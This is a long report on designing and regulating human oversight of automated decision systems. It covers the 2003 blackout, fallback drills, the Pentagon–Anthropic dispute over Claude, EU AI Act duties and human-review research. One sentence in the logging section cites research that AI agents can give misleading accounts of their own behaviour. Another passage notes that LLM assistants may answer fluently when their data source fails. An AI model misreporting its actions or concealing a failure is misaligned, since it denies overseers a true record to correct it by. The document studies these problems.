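Between 15:05 and 15:41, three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and went out of service. None was carrying more than its rated load, but each loss put more load on the lines that remained. At 15:42, a control-room operator told the computer staff about the alarm problem, 88 minutes after it began. The Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout* quotes the US energy secretary as saying the blackout "was largely preventable".

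This was an omission error on a huge scale. The operators also treated the lack of alarms as evidence against what callers were telling them, although a failed alarm system and a healthy grid both produce no alarms. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, the North American body for grid reliability, attributes the blackout to what people and organisations did or failed to do, rather than to the alarm program or the trees. FirstEnergy's alarm program had failed before, and the company still had no alarm to warn its operators when that happened.

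### Making a failure obvious

A silent failure does more harm than a visible one because it lasts longer and nobody compensates for it. Bainbridge's rule is that "automatic systems should fail obviously". Suppose staff checking by hand during a 30-minute visible outage miss 30 per cent of the problems that arise, while staff waiting for an alarm during a 90-minute silent outage miss 90 per cent. If problems arise at a steady rate, staff miss nine times as many during the silent outage.

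One way to do this is a heartbeat, a signal that a program sends at fixed intervals while it is working, with a separate device that sounds an alarm when the signal stops. But a heartbeat that shows only that a program is running could have missed the Ohio failure, since the frozen program passed the computer staff's checks. A better check feeds in a test fault every five minutes and confirms that an alarm reaches the operator. If the device had sounded after two missed tests, FirstEnergy's operators would have known of the failure by about 14:25, some 40 minutes before the first of the three lines failed.

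Screens should also show the age of their data. When FirstEnergy's servers stopped, the pens on its paper charts kept drawing the last value as a flat line, and the investigators found no sign that anyone noticed. A screen could show "last reading 12 minutes ago" and grey out the reading once it is too old to use. The screen must calculate the age from its own clock, because an age sent by the server would stay at "2 seconds ago" if the server froze.

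Failures can be even harder to notice in an assistant built on a language model, because it may still write a fluent answer when it can't reach the database it normally searches. A useful test is to ask it regularly for a fact that changes every hour and compare the answer with the original record.

### How the Pentagon came to depend on Claude

A working system can also become unavailable. Maven's language model had to run on classified networks, and Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models there, through a partnership with Palantir that began in November 2024, according to CSIS. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, later admitted that "we were single-threaded on one vendor". He said the Pentagon could not easily turn on a few other models because connecting another one to classified systems takes a lot of work.

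The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the relationship between the Pentagon and Anthropic broke down. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Agencies that already relied on them, including the Pentagon, were given six months to stop. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep sabotaged technology out of sensitive systems.

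The war with Iran began the next day, and American forces reportedly used Claude in it through Maven. On 5 March, the Pentagon gave its own units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. In mid-2026, CSIS wrote that SpaceX, OpenAI and Google had agreed to supply models for classified networks, but that it was unclear which, if any, Maven would use.

The government holds that elected leaders and their officials, not a company, should decide how the military uses its tools. In a memo justifying the designation, Michael also warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, argues that a company can't expect to become embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". A commander has good reason to worry about a supplier who might refuse at a critical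 moment.

Anthropic replies that it never tried to block a particular operation, that Claude is not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that those who wrote existing law did not foresee the surveillance AI makes possible. It offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The government did not rebut its evidence that it cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Anthropic believes the designation punished it for disagreeing in public.

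The courts have split. In August the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that on 25 September, in a second case, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law, holding that weighing the risks of new technology was the defense secretary's job.

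Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The 2–1 ruling still stood on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Changing supplier may restore the Pentagon's trust in the company behind the model, but one argument for the designation, that the model is unpredictable, would apply to any replacement as well. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it a black box.

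The Pentagon had to plan the removal of Claude just before a war in which it used the model. It allowed 180 days for the removal. Anthropic's security clearance had taken 18 months of vetting, so a new supplier that needed as long would have taken about three times the period allowed.

### When many organisations use the same model

The court's order names about a dozen federal bodies, not just the Pentagon, that cut off or barred Claude within roughly a week, including the Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for other agencies, suspended every Anthropic model on its shared AI service at once. On 2 March, three days after the president's order, the health department was telling staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which would have been much easier to do before signing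 the contract.

Organisations that depend on the same model lose it at the same time, although sharing it does not make an outage more likely for any one of them. Suppose ten agencies each lose their model on 1 per cent of days, or three or four days a year. If they use ten unrelated models, all ten are extremely unlikely to be down on the same day. If they all use one model, they all lose it on the same three or four days, and none can take over another's urgent work.

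Ten agencies that use one model may also share its mistakes, which are harder to notice than an outage. Because one error can affect all ten, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, as it is with analysts who use the same assistant. However, the agencies can pool their testing and warn each other about faults, but only if somebody collects the reports.

### What a fallback needs

A fallback is a tested way of making the decision when the system is unavailable or people don't trust it. It doesn't have to be as good as the system, only good enough for the decisions that can't wait. For example, a hypothetical flood control room might have a system that reads 12 river gauges, forecasts the water level and recommends which streets to evacuate.

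The plan starts with the minimum data needed to decide and a way to get each item without the system. In this case, the data are the gauge levels, which people near the river can read out by phone; the rain forecast, direct from the weather service; a printed map of the level at which each street floods; and a printed list of residents who need help to leave. The choice of data matters. In the 2003 blackout, a few charts that did not depend on FirstEnergy's servers worked all afternoon, but they mostly showed the frequency of the current, which was little use to the operators.

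The office then works out its staffing. If each phone reading takes two minutes and the office needs readings from all 12 gauges every 15 minutes, each round takes 24 minutes of work, so two people must share it. A third person makes the forecast and a fourth decides. A night shift of two therefore needs two more people on call.

The time available depends on the river. If the water takes five hours to rise from the warning mark to the top of the embankment, and the evacuation takes three, the office has two hours to notice the failure, make a forecast and give the order.

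An organization with too few people to do the system's work by hand has to plan to do less when the system is unavailable. A benefits office can keep paying claimants until the system returns. The small targeting cells that use Maven could not match its work by hand however much they practiced, so commanders would have to strike fewer targets without it.

Staff also need regular practice without the system. Bainbridge suggests a short period of hands-on control in each shift or, where that isn't possible, a simulator. In the flood office, each officer could forecast the next day's peak from the raw readings before looking at the system's forecast. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose to track skill with periodic "AI-off" tests and to calculate

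rate of change = (later unaided score − earlier unaided score) / time between the tests

A negative result would be a sign of lost skill. The measures have been tried only in a computer simulation, and a small office will struggle to use this one because scores based on few decisions vary widely by chance. To have a good chance of detecting a fall from 80 to 70 per cent correct, an office needs about 290 unaided decisions in each period. Twenty benefits reviewers who each decide one case a day unaided would reach that number in three weeks, but a flood office might need years, so it will learn more from drills.

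A switch-off rule sets out when staff must stop using the system and who can order them to stop. The flood office might switch the system off after two missed test alarms, when any of the three gauges nearest the town has sent nothing for 20 minutes, or when two forecasts in a row are wrong by more than 30 centimetres. Choosing these triggers involves the same trade-off as setting any alarm threshold. The duty officer should be able to switch the system off without asking anyone. Switching it back on should require a successful test alarm, confirmed by the person at the screen.

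It is best to settle the rule before an emergency. FirstEnergy's staff discussed a full restart that afternoon but decided against it because the grid was already precarious and a restart would have temporarily left them with even less information.

A second supplier protects against a cancelled contract, and against an outage if the two products fail independently. Suppose each is unavailable 1 per cent of the time. If their failures are unrelated, both are down at once for about 53 minutes a year. If one outage in ten hits both, perhaps because they use the same data centre, that rises to about nine and a half hours. A buyer should therefore ask which model and data centre each product uses, because two brands may be selling the same model. FirstEnergy's backup server failed because it had taken over the same stalled program as the main server.

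The second product also has to be ready. The office should get it through security checks in advance, give it a small share of real cases, and keep its own data and test cases in a form that any supplier can use. An organisation that can't afford this may manage with something simpler. A hospital ward, for example, could fall back on the National Early Warning Score, which needs no computer.

### A flood drill

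The flood office holds its drill at two in the morning, without warning the shift. Trainers use a separate copy of the system with data from an old flood, while another officer watches the real river. The trainers freeze the gauge readings but leave the screen on, because a blank screen would reveal the failure. In the old data, the water topped the embankment five hours after that point, so an evacuation order that goes out after two hours is too late.

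| Task | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the readings have stopped | Within 10 minutes | Later, or only after a hint |
| Switch off the system and call in two more people | Within 25 minutes | Later, or anyone goes on using the frozen readings |
| Read the gauges by phone | At least 10 of 12 within 45 minutes, including the three nearest the town | Fewer or later, or any of those three missing |
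| Estimate when the water will top the embankment | Within 75 minutes, and at most 30 minutes later than the true time | Later, or a more optimistic estimate |
| Order the evacuation | Within 90 minutes, for both streets at risk and the care home | Later, or any of them left out |

The shift has to pass every line to pass the drill. Suppose it notices the frozen readings only after 22 minutes, when a riverside resident happens to phone, then catches up and sends the right order after 88 minutes. The residents would have been safe, but the shift still fails because nobody may phone next time. The officers' forecasting was fine, so the remedy is a louder warning about old data.

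In some drills, the river should stop short of the embankment, and ordering an evacuation should count as a failure. Otherwise staff will learn that evacuating is always right. Trainers should also vary the fault. As Bainbridge points out, nobody can simulate a fault they have not thought of, so staff need general ways to diagnose faults more than a memorised response to one failure.

Passing one drill is weak evidence that a shift can decide without the system. A shift that would fail one time in five has an 80 per cent chance of passing one drill and a 41 per cent chance of passing four in a row. The office should repeat the drill with each shift several times a year, and again whenever the software, the staff or the supplier changes.

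## Assigning responsibility and meeting legal duties

The flood office's switch-off rule lets the duty officer stop using the system, but it also means that people can blame the officer for leaving it on. Such blame is fair only if the screen shows that the readings have stopped, the officer has practised the rule, and colleagues are on call to read the gauges by phone. Other people have to arrange these things in advance. An organisation should therefore decide who is responsible for what before it starts using a system, and check that each person can do their part.

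### Who must be able to do what

| Party | Must be able to | Needs |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Say where the system fails, and build in ways to override and stop it | Test results and customers' reports of errors |
| Organisation using it | Refuse to buy it, or suspend it later | A test with its own staff, and a fallback |
| Managers | Give reviewers enough time and training | Timings of real checks, and a budget for staff |
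| Person deciding | Notice wrong advice and reject it | Evidence from outside the system, time and authority |
| Person affected | Find out that a system was used, correct the facts and contest the result | Notice, an explanation, and someone with power to change the decision |

In the hypothetical benefits office, each reviewer gets 50 cases a day but has time to check only about 38 properly, so about 12 go through without a proper check however hard the reviewer works. If one of those 12 wrongly ends a family's benefits, the reviewer's name is on the decision, but the manager who set the workload had more power to prevent the error.

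### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this problem the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, Elish argues, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the technology and the organisations behind it, even if they had little control over what happened.

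One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room suggested that the valve was closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators misread the situation and made it worse, but they were working from a display that somebody else had designed.

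Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight can give people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm". They write that a person can intervene only with both enough understanding to see that something is wrong and enough control to change it. An investigator could also ask how long the person had to intervene and what would have happened to them if they had said no.

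People can also use the idea of a crumple zone to excuse too much. A reviewer is at fault for approving advice out of habit if they had half an hour to check it, a payslip on the screen that contradicted it, and full authority to reject it. Blaming the manager for a bad workload doesn't clear a careless reviewer, since both may have contributed to the same mistake.

### What suppliers must build under Article 14

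The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed general rules on this subject. Its main duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include many that help make decisions about benefits, credit, jobs, policing and asylum. Under the Act, the supplier is the "provider" and the organisation using the system is the "deployer". The Act does not cover systems made only for military or national security purposes.

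Article 14 deals with human oversight. As the European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build the necessary measures into the product or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. Either way, the people assigned to oversee the system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

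- understand what it can and cannot do, and spot when it is behaving abnormally
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the article names as automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that leaves it in a safe state.

Laws rarely name a psychological bias, and doing so makes it harder for a supplier to treat over-reliance as the customer's problem. But awareness is a weak remedy, since the trained doctors in Pakistan still did worse with corrupted advice. A warning in the manual could satisfy a lenient reading of the second point. A stricter reading, based on the general requirement of effective oversight, would require evidence that users reject wrong advice at a reasonable rate.

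The "safe state" for a machine with moving parts is usually standing still. For a benefits system, it should probably be continuing payments, because a stop button that froze every payment would do more harm than most of the system's errors.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule does not apply to police, border, migration or asylum work where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Officers may sometimes have no time to find a second person, but the exception can remove the second check where a false match could lead to an arrest or a deportation.

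### What users must do under Article 26

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's own duties. The deployer must follow the supplier's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative.

The article does not mention time, but "necessary support" could reasonably include it, since a reviewer with training and authority still can't do the job in two minutes. An organisation that has measured how long its reviews take and assigned enough staff to do them would find it much easier to show that it complied than one that has only training certificates.

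The deployer must also monitor the system. If the deployer has reason to think using the system as instructed presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the supplier and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use. After a serious incident, it must inform the supplier immediately, and then the authorities. The duty to suspend is a legal reason to have a fallback, because an organisation that can't work without its system will be tempted to decide the risk isn't serious.

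Deployers must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Six months may be too short for benefits decisions, since a claimant might discover a mistake a year later. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. Public authorities may not use a system that should be in the EU's public database but isn't.

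A separate duty to train staff covers AI systems of every kind, but lawmakers weakened it in 2026. Organisations used to have to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy", but now must take measures to support its development. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that the law no longer requires a particular outcome. The law firm adds that deployers of high-risk systems still have the more specific duty to choose competent and trained overseers.

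### The new dates

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. Both were due to take effect for most high-risk uses on 2 August 2026, but a few days earlier the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The stated reasons were that technical standards were late and that national authorities and the bodies that check products were not ready.

| System | High-risk rules apply |
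|---|---|
| New, for a listed use such as benefits, credit or recruitment | From 2 December 2027 |
| New, in a regulated product such as some medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| On the market before the relevant date | Only after a significant change to its design |
| On the market before the relevant date and intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) called the position of public authorities unclear, but the regulation gives the 2030 date explicitly.

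The exception for older systems could matter more than the delay. CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), which lawyers wrote and Microsoft promoted, says a company that lawfully puts one unit on the market before the deadline can keep selling the same design without meeting the high-risk requirements. The guide calls this "a strategically valuable opportunity". If this reading is right, in 2029 a bank could buy a credit-scoring system whose maker never had to design it for human oversight, and the bank would not have the deployer's duties either.

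Much depends on what counts as a significant change. A supplier may replace the language model inside an assistant several times a year, and a new model with different errors should presumably count. A buyer who doesn't want to wait until this is settled can write the abilities in Article 14 into the contract now.

### Human involvement does not remove high-risk status

According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, a supplier cannot avoid the rules by having a person make the final decision. A system for a listed use is high-risk because of its intended purpose, which adding a person does not change. The law requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so that oversight can't also exempt them from the category.

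Systems that don't materially influence a decision can be exempt. The supplier must show that the system does one of four things: performs a narrow procedural task, prepares for an assessment, improves work that a person has already completed, or detects patterns in past decisions. A system that profiles people is never exempt. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict such things as a person's reliability, health or behaviour.

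In the draft's examples, software that scans visa documents, files them in fixed folders and marks exact duplicates could be exempt, but it would lose the exemption if it labelled documents "useful" or "less useful". A tool that shows a benefits official the relevant law and internal guidance could also be exempt. If it produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case, it plays "a decisive role" and is not exempt.

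That wording fits the trial with professional analysts, in which an agent's advice strongly affected choices that the analysts formally made themselves.

The draft also affects one remedy for over-reliance, in which the reviewer records a judgement before seeing the system's. Software that checks a finished decision for contradictions, or links its conclusions to the evidence, could count as improving completed work, but software that proposes a substantially different answer would not. A supplier therefore can't avoid the rules just by showing the recommendation after the reviewer has decided, even though that order may improve the review.

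The Commission would also treat several modules or AI agents as one system if together they materially influence a decision about a person, so a supplier couldn't gain an exemption by splitting its product into parts. All of this could still change, since the Commission published the text as a draft for comment. The supplier makes the first assessment of its own product, so a doubtful exemption may last until an authority asks to see the reasoning.

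### Decisions based "solely" on a machine

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

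Because of the word "solely", organisations could seemingly avoid the rule simply by having an employee approve whatever the machine produces. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, limited a related manoeuvre in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved.

A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase the data she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to reveal which factors it used or how it weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

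The court ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22* notes that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases". If the court had accepted SCHUFA's defence that it had not made the decision, OQ would have had no way to get a proper explanation, because SCHUFA would have had no duty to give one and the lender had never seen the calculation. The ruling does not ban credit scoring, since one of the exceptions may apply.

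The case concerned a score that one company sells to another, so it does not settle how much work an official must do before a decision stops being "solely" automated. But an organisation can apply the same reasoning to itself by counting how often its staff overrule the system. Suppose the system is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases and reviewers overrule it in 10. Even if every override was correct, they caught only a fifth of the errors. A high override rate is much weaker evidence about the quality of review, because staff may be rejecting good advice.

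The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in a separate data protection package. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the European digital-rights group EDRi, reports that a compromise text in the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, appeared to drop them.

### What the affected person can ask for

The AI Act adds two rights for people subject to decisions involving AI. Deployers that use a listed high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about people must tell them that the system is being used. Under Article 86, someone whom such a decision significantly affects, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or rights, can demand an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right to an explanation does not cover systems used in critical infrastructure. It will probably have little effect before December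 2027, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply until then.

Unlike Article 22, this right also covers decisions that are not fully automated. A claimant could use it if an official stopped their benefits on a system's advice. A good answer might read: "The system recommended stopping your payments because it found a second income. The reviewer compared this with your bank statement for March and agreed." The claimant may see at once that the second income belongs to someone with a similar name.

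Claimants can help catch errors because they often know things about their own lives that neither the system nor the reviewer knows. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) criticizes research on human oversight for concentrating on the professional using the system and paying too little attention to whether the person being judged has the opportunity to understand and question the decision.

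Rights like these leave the work to people who may be ill, poor or unable to read the letter. Some will never appeal, so a low number of complaints doesn't prove that an organisation's decisions are right. Those who do appeal need a fresh review. A second official who starts by reading the same score may repeat the mistake, so the office should show that official the evidence and the claimant's account first.

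### American rules for agencies and medical software

The United States has no general law like the AI Act. In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memo M-25-21, which covers the federal government's own use of AI. The memo defines a use as "high-impact" when the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. It gave agencies a year to adopt minimum practices for these uses, including testing before launch, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, trained operators, human oversight and a way to appeal. It required an agency that could not comply to stop using the tool unless the agency's chief AI officer granted a waiver.

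The phrase "a principal basis" is hard to apply. Suppose software ranks 10,000 people by how suspicious their records look, and officers investigate the first 200. The agency can argue that the ranking is only a lead because an officer examines each file before acting. A critic can reply that the 200 would never have come to an officer's attention without the ranking. Both descriptions are accurate, so whether the safeguards apply can depend on which one the agency chooses. The European draft leaves less room for this argument because a tool that scores or ranks people for a listed use would rarely be exempt.

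Medical software is regulated differently, depending on whether a professional can check its advice. A 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations and don't have to rely primarily on them. In 2022 guidance, the FDA said that this exemption doesn't cover software for time-critical decisions, because a doctor in a hurry may not have time for such a review and is more prone to automation bias. The software it meant to regulate included sepsis alarms.

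The FDA revised its 2022 guidance in January 2026 to be more lenient towards some software that offers a single recommendation, so suppliers should not rely on the 2022 version. Its reasoning is still a sound way to divide responsibility. Suppliers should have to prove more beforehand when users have less chance to catch an error.

### Why weapons rules may miss decision support

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Their designs must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and many need approval from senior officials before development and again before use.

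Software that proposes a target for an officer to approve is not an autonomous weapon under that definition. Maven could therefore supply a thousand targets in a day without the special review that a single self-guided drone might need. International talks on banning or limiting autonomous weapons leave the same gap insofar as they focus on machines that attack without a person's approval.

An officer asked to approve a strike can refuse, and the laws of war still require those who plan an attack to do what is feasible to verify that the target is military. Those laws applied to the strike on the school in Minab whether or not AI played any part in it. But the duty to verify does not ensure that officers have time to do so. A rule for decision support could set a minimum checking time for each kind of target, or limit how many targets one officer may approve in an hour. Commanders would object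 that an enemy observes no such limit, and they would be right when defending against incoming missiles. The objection is weaker for buildings that planners have had on a list for years.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Most of these rules assume that a person can catch a system's mistakes. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examines 41 policy documents from around the world, 23 of them laws or bills, and argues that this assumption is usually false. Some policies, like the GDPR, restrict decisions made solely by machines. Others require a person to make the final decision, as Canada does for federal agencies' high-risk systems. Still others call for "meaningful" human review, as Washington State does for some uses of facial recognition.

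Green argues that most research finds people can't reliably do what these oversight policies ask of them, and that the policies therefore make things worse by creating "a false sense of security". An agency can adopt a faulty or unfair system, point to the official who reviews its output, and blame that official when something goes wrong. Without the promise of oversight, the agency might have had to defend the system itself.

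Green proposes making government institutions justify their use of an algorithm before they adopt it. An agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and give evidence that the planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. It would then publish the explanation, and could use the system only after the public had reviewed and approved it. Green would neither ban algorithms from government nor let them run alone, and accepts evidence that they can be more accurate and consistent than officials.

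The trials with deliberately wrong advice strongly support the first step if oversight means catching individual errors, but the step is weaker if the aim is better decisions overall. In the pooled experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, people with AI did better on average than people alone, even though they didn't catch every mistake. An agency could truthfully say that its reviewers miss many of the system's errors and that claimants are still better off than before. Green's proposal would let the agency present evidence of this.

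Requiring prior approval can also cause harm, because the existing way of deciding makes mistakes too. Suppose an office makes 1,000 decisions a day, and a new system would cut wrong decisions from 10 to 6 per cent. A review lasting 125 working days would then lead to 5,000 avoidable errors. Now suppose the system would raise the rate to 14 per cent, and without a review nobody would notice for 500 working days. The review would then prevent 20,000 errors. If the review is always correct, it is worth the delay when the chance that the system is harmful is above one in five. A small trial during the review would reduce the harm from waiting. Where the office never learns the outcomes of its decisions, a bad system could last much longer than 500 days, which strengthens Green's case.

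### Staff who did not follow faulty scores

The best-known evidence against Green's first step comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The county's child-welfare tool was one of two controversial systems whose documents Green examined. Staff there answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which to investigate. The tool gives each case a risk score from 1 to 20, but a technical fault sometimes made it show staff the wrong score.

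In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova compared the scores staff saw with the correct scores. Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score on the screen was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The study used real decisions about families, so the result can't be an effect of an artificial test.

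Unlike participants in many experiments, the staff had information of their own. They had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so a score that didn't fit what they already knew would have looked odd. This probably explains much of the difference from the trials in which doctors could hardly tell right advice from wrong, though nobody has tested the explanation directly.

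The study offers only limited support for oversight. It counted a score as wrong if it differed from what the model should have produced, so it can't show whether staff would notice a model that worked as designed but was unfair to poor families, the kind of flaw that worries Green most. Staff were less likely to follow faulty scores, but that is well short of catching every one. The result shows that people can sometimes oversee an algorithm, but it doesn't refute Green's claim that they can't do so reliably. It also concerns one fault in one county, so an agency elsewhere would still need evidence about its own staff.

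### Oversight in several layers

Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment when the system gives its output on a particular case. Gaube and colleagues, whose framework came out of a 2025 seminar of researchers from several fields, define it more broadly as a deliberate activity carried out by named and trained people. They say an organisation should judge oversight by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe, and they divide it into at least three layers.

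In a hospital that uses AI to look for bleeding in brain scans, the real-time layer is the radiologist who corrects the report on one patient. The systemic layer is a designer who reviews results from many patients and retrains the model if its performance drifts. The compliance layer might be an officer who requires retraining based on patient reports. Each layer needs its own information and power to intervene.

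The framework also separates three goals that policies often confuse. The least demanding is a handover, in which a person takes charge when the system fails. The next is for the person to detect the system's errors. The most demanding is for the person and the system to do better together than either would alone. A duty officer who passes every flood drill has shown only the first ability, so an organisation should state which of the three it expects from the people it appoints.

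*Keeping an Eye on AI* proposes a way to organise the work but does not test whether organisations that use it do less harm. Its layers still answer part of Green's criticism, because some faults are almost impossible to see one case at a time. Suppose the benefits system wrongly recommends stopping payments to 8 per cent of claimants with irregular incomes and 2 per cent of everyone else. A reviewer who gets 5 irregular cases and 45 others each day will see, on average, 0.4 errors among the irregular cases and 0.9 among the others. Even a reviewer who caught every error would find more of them in the ordinary cases and might never suspect a problem with the irregular ones.

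An analyst who counts a month's cases would find about 160 errors among 2,000 claimants with irregular incomes (8%) and 360 among 18,000 others (2%), an obvious difference. The office should assign this count to a named person who can suspend the system for claimants with irregular incomes. Without that power, the analyst will also be responsible for errors they cannot stop.

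## Checking results and investigating errors after launch

An analyst can count a system's errors among claimants with irregular incomes only if someone has kept a record of each decision. These records are hard to reconstruct later because new data overwrites old data, suppliers replace their models, and reviewers forget.

### What to record for each decision

The table shows a possible log entry for one case in the hypothetical benefits office.

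| Item | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and their age | Bank data, 40 days old | Whether the facts were wrong or out of date |
| Advice and model version | "Stop payment", version 4.2 | Whether the same model repeats the advice |
| Stated confidence | 83 per cent | Whether the system is calibrated |
| The screen as the reviewer saw it | Saved image | Whether contrary evidence was visible |
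| Time spent and documents opened | 3 minutes, no bank statement | Whether the reviewer had checked |
| The person's choice and reason | Accepted, "undeclared income" | Whether the reason fits the evidence |
| Outcome and its date | Reversed on appeal after five months | Whether the decision was right |

The outcome can be right, wrong or unknown, and the office should not count an unknown outcome as right just because nobody complained. The office should keep the log for as long as an appeal can take, even if the law allows a shorter period.

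An AI agent's log also needs to include the steps the agent took. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that reviewing outputs alone misses some errors and that agents can give misleading accounts of their own behaviour.

### When the advice changes the outcome

When a sepsis alarm sounds, a doctor gives antibiotics and the patient stays well, the log doesn't show whether the alarm helped prevent sepsis or was false. A bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Fraud investigators mostly examine the claims that a system flags, so their figures rarely include the fraud it misses.

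Investigators can estimate how much fraud a system misses by auditing a random sample of the cases it did not flag. Suppose a system flags 500 of 10,000 claims, and investigators find fraud in 200 of the 500. Those results alone give no estimate of missed fraud, so the investigators also examine 300 of the other 9,500 claims, chosen at random, and find 6 frauds, or 2 per cent. That suggests the system missed about 190 frauds and caught only about half of the total. The estimate is rough, since 6 frauds in a sample of 300 is consistent with about 70 to 410 missed frauds in all.

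*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) shows why old results can't replace fresh audits. If fraud can change in any way, past outcomes and current scores give no useful guarantee about the present error rate. Long delays before outcomes are known can rule out automation that would otherwise be acceptable. Total workload does not steadily rise or fall as auditing increases, presumably because people must review almost everything when there are too few audits, and too many audits take up the time that automation saves.

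Audits can't show what would have happened to the patient without the alarm. To find out, an organisation can introduce the system in stages, as the software company did with its customer-support agents. If a hospital starts using it in five of ten wards, chosen at random, in January and in the rest in July, it can compare the two groups over the same months. A flu outbreak would affect both groups, so the hospital would be less likely to mistake its effects for the system's.

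### Why override rates mislead

If a system is wrong in 5 per cent of cases and people override it in 1 per cent, they catch at most a fifth of its errors. A higher override rate does not necessarily mean that they catch more. Suppose the system gives 50 wrong answers in 1,000 yes-or-no cases and reviewers override 50 answers, a rate of 5 per cent. If they override exactly the wrong ones, no errors remain, but if they override 50 correct ones, the number of errors rises to 100.

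*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) describes an experiment in which people tried to detect deception with an AI model's help, and overriding the model made the results worse. Given one deceptive case and one honest one, the accurate model alone could tell which was which 90 per cent of the time. People who saw its predictions could do so only 76 per cent of the time.

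To find out whether overrides are correct, the office can have specialists decide a sample of cases again without seeing the advice or the first decision. Suppose the office handles 20,000 cases a month and reviewers override the advice in 200 of them. The specialists find that 60 of 100 sampled overrides were right and 13 of 300 sampled acceptances were wrong. At these rates, reviewers caught about 120 errors that month and accepted about 860, so they caught roughly 12 per cent.

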